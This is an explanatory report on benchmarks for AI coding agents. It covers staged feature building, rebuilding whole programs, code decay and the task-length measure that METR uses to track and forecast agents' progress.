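To build the tasks, the researchers searched the histories of 53 open-source projects for features that programmers had extended step by step. This produced 73 features, each with 2 to 10 stages. The programmers had changed a median of 426 lines of code per stage, not counting tests. Each stage comes with a written description of the required behaviour and the exact interface. The agent keeps the same conversation and the same copy of the project throughout. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never learns the results, and a final set of tests checks the complete feature.

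In October 2026, ten agents passed the first stage of a feature 62.7% of the time and produced a complete, working feature 28.5% of the time. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. Only Grok 4.7 completed any feature with five or more stages, and it did so twice.

Some of this fall occurs because an agent has to pass every stage. An agent that had done everything right so far passed the next stage about 70% of the time. A feature with three stages would then succeed in 0.63 × 0.70 × 0.70, or about 31%, of attempts, which is close to the measured figure. The calculation assumes that an agent never recovers from a failed stage, and only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a working feature.

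Wang and colleagues found two reasons for this: early mistakes spread, and agents rarely notice them. Agents met the next stage's new requirements 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but 22.6% of the time after failing one. Differences in difficulty between features would produce some of that gap, but it was almost as wide when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

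The agents' own tests passed at the end of about three quarters of the stages, but the new behaviour was correct in only 52.7% of those stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. An agent that has misread a requirement will usually repeat the mistake in its test. In a sample of 60 stages where the agent's tests passed despite an error, the instructions explicitly stated the first requirement the agent got wrong in 34. When a stage ended with a failing test, the agent usually blamed an older or unrelated problem (321 of 367 stages). It had checked this by running the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321 stages.

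Other explanations account for less. Stages in which the harness condensed a long conversation had success rates only about five or six percentage points lower than comparable stages. Agents also seldom broke code that already worked. When the new feature was correct on the final code, older parts of the project had stopped working in only 3.3% of runs.

All these results are for L4. Tencent had its own tests for L1 to L3, but Wang and colleagues report no scores from them, so we don't know how many points a user's feedback would add. It would probably add many, because Patel and colleagues' agents repaired most defects once somebody had described them, which is roughly the help a user gives at L2. At L3 the user gives much less help but still tells the agent to look for defects, which agents at L4 mostly fail to do. The easiest improvement for a team may be to run an independent check after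 each stage and give the agent the result. Checking only the latest addition isn't enough, because a quarter of the runs that passed the last stage's tests failed the tests of the whole feature.

A second benchmark of this kind, SlopCodeBench, suggests that the newest models still have trouble. Agents extend their own code through 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. On the strict measure published by Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra leads, passing 16.3% of the checkpoints, and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 14.3%. Both pass around 70% or more if only the core tests count.

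### Specifications that a computer can check

If agents lose track of what they were supposed to build, one remedy is to write the requirements in a form a computer can check. A specification, or statement of what software must do, is ordinarily text, which an agent may read at the start and neglect two hundred steps later. An executable specification is a program that inspects the code and reports unmet requirements.

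*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a different research group than FeatureArc, describes a system that has the agent write such specifications before it writes the feature. The agent first splits the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it traces the chain of functions that must work together and justifies every link with evidence from both the request and the existing code. For instalments, the chain might run from the checkout page to the payment plan, then to the service that charges the card and on to the order record.

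The system then turns each chain into two sets of checks. The structural checks test whether each function exists and connects to the next one as planned, and whether the right data passes between them. The other set covers behaviour, including results, unusual inputs and changes of state, such as an order going from "partly paid" to "paid". The agent runs both sets as it works and keeps editing until they pass or it runs out of steps.

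On FeatureBench's 30 lite tasks, CodeSpec with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed an average of 70.7% of the new features' tests, compared with 62.6% for the same model in a simple harness without specifications. Leaving out only the behaviour checks lowered CodeSpec's figure to 64.0%, and leaving out only the structure checks lowered it to 66.6%. CodeSpec doubled the cost per task from 9 cents to 18.

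The form of the specification mattered most for long requests. The researchers also ran a version that planned the chains the same way but kept them as text. For requests under 3,000 words, the two versions did about equally well. For requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, the executable version passed 71.8% of the tests and the text version passed 43.8%. On one task, which involved tracking requests across several parts of a program called MLflow, the text version named all the main parts but left some unconnected. These comparisons divide 30 tasks into smaller groups, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

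CodeSpec helped less with finishing whole features. It resolved 9 of the 30 lite tasks, compared with 7 for the simple harness, and 28 of all 200 tasks, compared with 25. On a subset of 100 tasks, the simple harness resolved more, 24 to 17. That is hard to reconcile with the simple harness's total of 25 on the full set, which would mean it resolved only one of the other 100 tasks.

One likely reason is that the agent writes the specifications itself. It can use them to catch a connection it planned and forgot, but if it misunderstood the request, the checks will contain the same misunderstanding, as the agents' own tests did in FeatureArc. Help from someone who already knew the right answer made a much bigger difference. In LoLBench, that help was file lists and interfaces taken from the real solution. In FeatureBench, it was the real tests, and GPT-5.1-Codex tripled its score once it could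 see them. The models and tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a person's time is well spent on the specification, or at least on reading the agent's draft before it starts to build.

### What maintainers accept

Benchmark makers choose which features to include, often for their difficulty. Real projects show what happens to the work people give to agents. AIDev, a public dataset, contains 932,791 pull requests written by coding agents. Researchers usually judge such pull requests by their acceptance rate, the share that maintainers merge.

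In a 2026 study of mobile apps, maintainers accepted agents' new features and bug fixes more often than their refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) or their changes to the build process, which turns source code into an app that a phone can run. Features are the hard part of the benchmarks, but a feature in a pull request may be as small as a single new button. People also choose which features to give agents, and may well keep the difficult ones for themselves.

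The ranking may also reflect maintainers' preferences more than agents' abilities. A maintainer has a reason to accept a slightly clumsy new feature because it is useful to users. Refactoring has no visible benefit for users and may break working code, and a faulty build can stop the whole team's work. A cautious maintainer could therefore reject a refactoring that is as well written as a feature they accept.

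Acceptance is an imperfect sign of quality for other reasons. Some maintainers merge without a recorded review, and a careful review can still miss a defect, as with the pytest change. Maintainers' standards also vary. In METR's study, they rejected some human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged. A merged pull request may include corrections that a person made after the agent finished, yet it still counts as the agent's success. Maintainers may also reject good code because the team no longer wants the feature.

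## Designing and building whole systems

An agent that builds a whole system has to make thousands of decisions that developers have already made when an agent only adds a feature, such as instalment payments, to an existing online shop. It chooses the programming language, divides the program into parts, and decides how the parts exchange data and where the program stores it.

People call several different tasks "system design". Suppose a clinic has a booking program that runs only on old computers, and it asks an agent for a copy that behaves the same way on new ones. The agent can settle any doubt about how the copy should behave by running the old program. A clinic with no such program has to describe what it wants, and the agent has to ask about any gaps in the description or guess. If the clinic's own programmers will extend the system for the next ten years, the agent also has to choose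 a structure that they can understand and change.

Researchers have measured how well agents rebuild existing programs in the most detail. Tests that ask agents to build a system from a description are newer, and they often still check the result against an existing program that the agent never sees. There is little evidence on how well agents structure code that others must maintain, and much of it comes from agents extending their own code.

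### Rebuilding a program from the outside

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs. These range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The median program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files. The agent receives the user documentation and the finished program, which it can run but not read. It then has up to 1,000 steps and six hours, without internet access, to write a program that behaves the same way, in any language and with any structure.

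Much of the work consists of experimenting with the original program. To rebuild a tool that extracts values from data files, an agent might give the original a file with a missing bracket, see which error message it prints, and write code that prints the same message. The four models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions on the original program.

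The hidden tests came from a kind of fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs and recording what it does. A separate agent, which could read the original source code, tried inputs and turned the results into tests. It tracked which lines of the program its tests had run and wrote more tests to reach the rest. Yang and colleagues then discarded any test that the original program didn't pass reliably, and any that a dummy program could pass. The median task had 770 tests. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests.

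In May 2026, none of nine models fully rebuilt a single program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A full rebuild has to pass every test, which is a strict standard. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 only 46% of the time. But Yang and colleagues point out that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, so a program that passes 95% of the tests may still have one.

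Scores began to rise within a week. Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved one task at two effort settings, once in C and once in Python. By August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine programs, more than four times the previous best, according to the newsletter The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026). The nine included SQLite and FFmpeg, and no model had been able to rebuild FFmpeg in May.

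Nine programs are only 4.5% of the benchmark, but rebuilding FFmpeg without seeing its code is still remarkable. That doesn't mean users could switch to the new version. FFmpeg's generated tests ran only 46.7% of the original's lines, so more than half of its code could do things that no test checked. The tests also don't measure speed, which matters for a video converter. Yang and colleagues warn that a rebuilt program could pass even if it were orders of magnitude slower than the original.

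### One long file

ProgramBench leaves every design decision to the agent, so Yang and colleagues could compare the agents' choices with those of the original programmers. They used only the 207 runs from the May experiment that passed at least 75% of the tests. The table's figures for functions cover only Claude Opus 4.7.

| Median | Original program | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
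| Files | 15 | 3 |
| Functions | 133 | 39 |
| Average lines per function | 25 | 29 |

In 60% of these runs, the agent put the whole program into one, two or three files. People usually split a program of this size into many small files, so that someone changing how it reads dates, for example, can find that part without reading the rest. Some agents also hardly revised their code. GPT-5.4 typically produced nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed an existing file.

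A version that fails a quarter of the tests may lack some of the original's features, which would explain part of the difference in length. The tests also gave no credit for a tidy layout. The models might have arranged their files differently for a program they expected other people to maintain, but ProgramBench can't show whether they would have.

The choice of language is easier to judge, since it can affect whether the program works. The agents wrote in Python in 36% of all runs, although none of the original programs was mostly Python. When Yang and colleagues required a different language from the original's, they expected scores to fall because models could no longer rely on remembered code. The two Claude Opus models scored lower, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points, which suggests that the GPT models had been choosing languages that suited them badly.

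### Rebuilding with some of the tests visible

MirrorCode sets a similar task but gives the agent much more feedback. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced the benchmark in June as a way to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. Epoch AI built it with METR from 25 programs, including tools for biology, cryptography and file compression. As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it also receives about two thirds of the tests and can score its code against them at any time. The rest stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the answers to the tests it has seen. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches exactly on every test.

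Claude Opus 4.7 had not fully rebuilt any program on ProgramBench, but it led the first MirrorCode results with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. Every model failed on MirrorCode's most complex programs. The two benchmarks use different programs and budgets. Opus 4.7's runs on ProgramBench cost $3.81 on average, while a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

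More time or steps alone would probably not have made the ProgramBench runs succeed, because in 98.1% of them the agent submitted its work before reaching either limit. The agents in SWE-sweep also tended to stop early. An agent that can't see any tests has to judge when the copy is good enough, whereas visible tests that fail show that the work isn't finished.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* features gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. It estimates that an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree without AI. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a command for changing date labels. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although Epoch AI reasonably describes the result as near-perfect.

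The models have probably seen the source code of these programs during training, as they had with the fixes in SWE-bench. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation and found that agents had rebuilt some programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them. Memorisation may still have raised the scores, but it was evidently neither sufficient nor always necessary for success. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task reworking of ProgramBench with stricter checks on the tests, adds that a model that has read a program's code can't necessarily recall it from watching what the program does.

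### Building from a description

A clinic with no old program gives the agent nothing to copy. FeatureBench's few from-scratch tasks came with a full description and an exact interface, but real requests are seldom that complete.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents build software from a vague description. Its 480 tasks, in 12 programming languages, are based on working open-source projects. The researchers wrote a detailed account of what each project did, then removed some unusual cases, interface details and requirements for the structure. The result reads like a short note from a product manager. The agent can ask a simulated user about anything that seems to be missing. This user is a program that can answer only from a file of the removed details, so it can't invent requirements or reveal the original code. Tests then compare the finished program's behaviour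 with the original's, including on inputs at the limits of what it should accept.

A request for a program that reads data files, for example, may not specify the file formats or how to handle a damaged file. The agent can ask, but only if it realises that these details are missing.

Six models, each tested in two harnesses, usually got the visible behaviour right but struggled with the removed details and with fitting a large program together. Asking questions recovered only part of the performance they lost when requirements were blurred. Agents that uncovered more of the missing requirements did not necessarily pass more tests. They would learn how a damaged file should be handled, for example, but then fail to implement it. Peng and colleagues see this failure to implement what agents learned as the main bottleneck, ahead of asking the questions.

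*τ^τ-Bench* (pronounced "hyper-tau-bench"; Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an even messier description of what to build. The agent has to build a customer-service system for an airline, a shop, a phone company or a bank, using the kind of records such a business keeps, including handbooks, old support conversations, spreadsheets and recordings. Some requirements are missing from these records, and only a simulated client can supply them. The agent also has to decide whether to use one model for every conversation or divide the work among several, and it must keep the cost of each conversation within a budget. Simulated customers then use the system to try to cancel flights or dispute fees.

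The best of six combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built systems that handled 23.9% of these conversations correctly, compared with 82.2% for systems built by experts. The agents searched the records for keywords when the task required reading them, and they rarely questioned the client. The tests they wrote repeated their own misunderstandings, as FeatureArc also found with single features. An experienced designer would normally sketch two or three designs and compare their drawbacks before building one, but the agents mostly skipped this step and tended to patch the first design that ran instead of trying another.

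### Long builds by teams of agents

Companies have also described single, much larger projects in which many agents worked at once. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, for three families of processor.

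The agents had no manager. Each worked on its own copy of the project, claimed a job by writing a note in a shared folder, merged its changes with the other agents' when it finished, and started on the next job. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code and put most of his effort into the agents' working environment, especially the tests. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes the agents kept making, and wrote new checks for them. When new features began to break old ones, he added an automatic check that every change had to pass.

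The agents stopped making progress when they tried to build Linux. Until then, they had been working on hundreds of separate tests, so each agent had a different failure to fix. Building Linux was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, the standard C compiler, to build most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to build the rest. If the result didn't work, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, and each agent could look for a different fault.

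The finished compiler lacked a part that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs, so it called on GCC for that step. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke something that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

A month earlier Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had reported a larger project. Hundreds of agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code, though the amount of code is little evidence of the browser's quality. Cursor had first given all the agents equal roles, but twenty agents did only as much work as two or three because they waited for one another. They also avoided difficult jobs in favour of small, safe changes. The company then had some agents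 plan and assign the work and others carry it out. Outside developers who tried the published code soon afterwards found that it didn't compile, a problem Cursor later fixed.

Both projects were closer to rebuilding existing software than to designing a system from scratch, as in the clinic example. Published standards define what C code means and how a browser should display a page, and finished compilers and browsers were available for comparison. Carlini's method for Linux depended on already having a correct compiler.

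It is also unclear how much a team adds. Yang and colleagues note that teams of agents haven't consistently done better than a good single agent on SWE-bench, and MirrorCode's 19-day run used a simple harness with no team. The results of these projects also depend on more than the model. In *Position*, a paper arguing about what coding benchmarks should measure, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) collected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a test of command-line tasks in nine harnesses. The scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%. The same 16 agents might have produced a much better compiler, or none at all, if someone else had written the tests and the work had been divided differently.

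### Why design is hard to grade

Suppose two agents each build the clinic's booking system, and both systems pass every test. One agent stores the opening hours in a single place, which the rest of the program reads. The other writes the hours separately into the booking page, the reminder messages, the staff calendar and a dozen other places. When the clinic starts opening on Saturdays two years later, a programmer can update the first system with one edit but needs fifteen for the second. If the programmer overlooks the reminder messages, patients will receive the wrong times.

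No test of behaviour on the day of delivery could have distinguished the two systems. Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, which builds tools for coding agents, criticise hidden tests in general for this limitation.

Comparing the agent's design with one that experts consider good doesn't solve the problem, because several designs can be right. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote the same program in C and in Python, and both versions passed every test. Tests based on one programmer's solution can reject equally good ones, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Gorinova and colleagues consider such tests fair only when the request is so specific that the agent has no real choices to make, but a request like that leaves little design to grade. ProgramBench tests only what the program does, so it is fair to every design, but its scores don't show whether a design is bad.

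Gorinova and colleagues would rather grade properties that any good solution should have. New code should reuse existing code instead of duplicating it, follow the project's conventions, and avoid tangled dependencies between parts of the system. The second booking system would fail on duplication, regardless of its other design choices. The researchers admit that for most tasks, nobody yet knows how to write such rules so that graders can apply them reliably.

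In the FrontierCode benchmark, experienced open-source maintainers wrote the criteria for each task, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new edition with larger tasks and stricter demands on design. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on both editions, but its score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. Grok 4.7 fell much further, from 47.6% to 28.6%, so models with similar scores on easier tasks can differ considerably on harder ones. The larger tasks would have lowered the scores even without the new demands on design. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, says that models still struggle to foresee the long-term consequences of their changes.

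On Senior SWE-Bench, which uses a model to judge taste, the best result on the stricter measure has risen to 34.7%. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* also lists a newer test, LibraryDesignBench, for designing libraries, which are collections of code that other programmers build on. Those programmers depend on the names and arrangement of a library's parts, so a bad choice there is unusually hard to undo.

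These grades are predictions, whether they come from a maintainer or a model. A reviewer who dislikes the second booking system expects it to cause trouble later, but may be wrong because the clinic might never change its hours.

### Changing the code to see what happens

SlopCodeBench replaces the prediction with an experiment in which the agent has to keep extending its own code. For example, the agent might first build a tool that searches Python files and later learn that the tool must handle other languages too. The instructions never prescribe the internal structure, so each new requirement tests the agent's earlier choices. Unlike FeatureArc, SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself.

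The first edition had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues (2026) used it to track two signs of decay. Verbosity is the share of the code that is redundant or duplicated, and structural erosion occurs when the program's complexity is increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Verbosity rose in about 90% of the runs and erosion in 80%. None of the 11 models completed a whole problem. The agents' code was 2.2 times as verbose as the code in 48 open-source projects written by people. The researchers followed 20 of those projects through their histories and found that the human code stayed roughly level, while the agents' code got worse with each extension.

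Asking for cleaner code gave the agents a better starting point but didn't stop the decline in code quality. A programmer who finds the opening hours in three places will often combine them before going on, but the agents mostly added a fourth copy.

Neither measure proves that the code became harder to change. An overgrown function is hard for a person to work on because they can hold only a little of it in mind, but it may be less of a problem for a model. The benchmark also uses small programs that are extended only a few times, which is very different from ten years of work by a changing team. But even the newest models fail most checkpoints on the strict measure, so the later extensions are not going smoothly.

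### The case for throwing code away

All of this assumes that somebody will have to maintain the code. Programmers care about structure largely because their time is expensive, and rewriting a working program has usually been the most expensive way to improve it. If an agent can rewrite a program overnight for a few hundred dollars, a team could leave bad structure alone until it slows down their work, and then have the agent write a new version.

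The gotree result gives this idea some practical support. For $251, less than many engineers earn in a day, Opus 4.7 reproduced work that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A team replacing its own program would have an easier task than the benchmark sets, since its agent could read the old code and run every old test. The price will probably fall too. A team that expects to replace its programs this cheaply has less reason to worry about ProgramBench's single long files, because nobody would need to open them.

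The argument depends on knowing exactly what the old program does. Epoch AI's agents had the original and a large set of tests, and their version still differed in one case out of 2,001, which somebody who used that command would notice. Many real programs have far fewer tests, and their users come to rely on behaviour that nobody wrote down. The old code contains all of that behaviour, but an agent may misread tangled code just as a person would. There is also little reason to expect the second version to be better structured if the same model writes it under the same instructions. The rewrite may only reset the decay that SlopCodeBench measures.

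Some design decisions also involve things outside the code that an agent can replace. Once the clinic has stored 50,000 appointments in one format, a new program has to read that format or convert every record without losing any. If a pharmacy has connected its system to the clinic's, the new version must respond to the pharmacy's requests exactly as before, or the pharmacy has to rewrite its system too. When an agent can easily rewrite code, the arrangement of files and functions matters less, at least in small, well-tested programs that one team controls. The format of the stored data and the connections to other systems still need as much care as before, so an engineer with an hour to spend on an agent's design should probably begin there.

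## Task length as a common measure, and what it forecasts

Scores from SWE-bench Verified, LoLBench and ProgramBench cannot be combined into one trend, because different researchers chose the tasks for each. METR instead measures tasks in a common unit, the time a human expert needs to complete them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

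Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed task length as a measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is a sensible measure because, as METR observed at the time, agents struggled more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. FeatureArc later found the same weakness when agents built features in stages.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. From January 2026 the set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours.

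METR then pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

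Next, an agent attempts every task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, P, from the task's length, t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and P is one half. METR fits h and β to the agent's passes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. The same curve also gives the 80% horizon.

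Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. Each doubling of the task's length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%, which gives these figures:

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 24 minutes | 95% |
| 4 minutes | 99% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Many small jobs don't count as one long task, so on METR's scale, Claude's 800 bug fixes at Anthropic are 800 tasks of about a day each.

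### Why half the time isn't enough

If the online shop gives this imaginary agent a hundred 12-hour jobs, it should expect about 50 to fail. That may be acceptable if a reliable test rejects the failures, because the shop then loses only the cost of the runs. If nobody checks the work, about 50 faulty changes will reach customers. The shop would have to limit the agent to 24-minute jobs to reduce the expected failures to five in a hundred. The length of task a team can safely delegate therefore depends as much on its checks as on the agent.

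An agent that fails a task is likely to fail it again, so a team can't rely on repeated runs to fix the problem. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon when METR first measured it. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if the attempts were independent.

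For unsupervised work, a 99% horizon would be more useful than a 50% one, but METR doesn't publish it. Measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and METR finds it hard to get reliable human times for those. A few broken tasks could also change the result completely, since even one false failure in a hundred matters at that level.

The 99% row in the example is therefore only what the formula gives. Real agents sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the curve handles this badly. METR tested the effect by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without the easy failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, so in the real fit it was only a little over one hour, about half the illustrative agent's.

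The published 80% horizons also contain less information than they seem to. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit its top and bottom separately. As a result, METR points out, a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR says it added the 80% figure partly as an afterthought.

### From minutes to a working week

The first five rows of this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and the last row dates from the following weeks. The interval is the range in which the true figure probably lies.

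| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

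METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. In March it lowered the estimate to 12 hours after finding a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the true figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little below those in the table.

In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. It also thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, since the model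 still sometimes misread subtle instructions.

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives the horizon's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

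### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's first trend estimate, published in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR said that if this continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. Models reached week-long software tasks, at 50% reliability, in 20 months.

They were early because growth had sped up, which was hard to establish at the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours was possible by then, and concluded that progress was faster than before but not by much. In January 2026, METR calculated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those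 released since 2024.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and couldn't keep doing so once that share was large. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's two January figures. Because the tasks have changed, this comparison can't show whether progress has slowed.

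Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made a more specific prediction on 14 January 2026. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. If the long-run trend continued, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

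Seven weeks later, Cotra thought the forecast already looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) was written after Opus 4.6 had scored 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that score literally because its uncertainty interval was so wide, but found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. METR's set contained 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

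The revision was in the right direction. A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result is well above the January median and close to the top of the original range. But it is lower than the fastest trends would have produced. Twelve hours in early February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have become about 75 by late November. The February figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so this gap isn't evidence of a slowdown, and we can learn little about the trend by comparing any two models.

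### Too few long tasks

The wide intervals come mainly from a shortage of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as the older set, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. With the older set, the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* concluded that there wasn't enough data.

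A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that it has published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of machine learning tasks on which the model had done exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the model is just good at that kind of work. The trend also changed when METR moved from its old task set to the January one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

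METR has responded by adding tasks. In January the additions lowered the top of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the November update extends the scale further. The trend is also more certain than any single point on it, because it rests on many models over several years and because, as another commenter on the same post replied, many different curves produce the same exponential growth. But the problem returns with every generation of models. Having four people attempt a single ten-week task would mean paying for most of a year's work, so METR will probably have to estimate the length of its longest tasks.

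### Tidy tasks and hired experts

METR's tasks also differ from most work in that each is self-contained and a program can score the answer. Adding instalments to the shop's checkout might depend on a refund policy that only the manager knows, and no existing test would show whether customers understood the new page. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work. It reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score, as in its own study of maintainers.

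The defence is that METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, argued in a later discussion on Transformer that this isn't independent support because the other benchmarks have the same faults: annotators guess many task lengths, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. This is a good reason not to count each field as a separate confirmation, but it doesn't show that the growth is illusory, since models trained for a kind of task really can do more of it.

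The objection is more serious for anyone who applies the trend to all of programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress in three of the measures it examined, mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models on them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that OpenAI and Google report far shorter horizons for real work inside their own companies. But a single horizon can also understate what agents do when checking is unusually easy. Cotra mentions the browser and the C compiler, which would have taken people weeks or months, and rebuilding gotree is a similar case.

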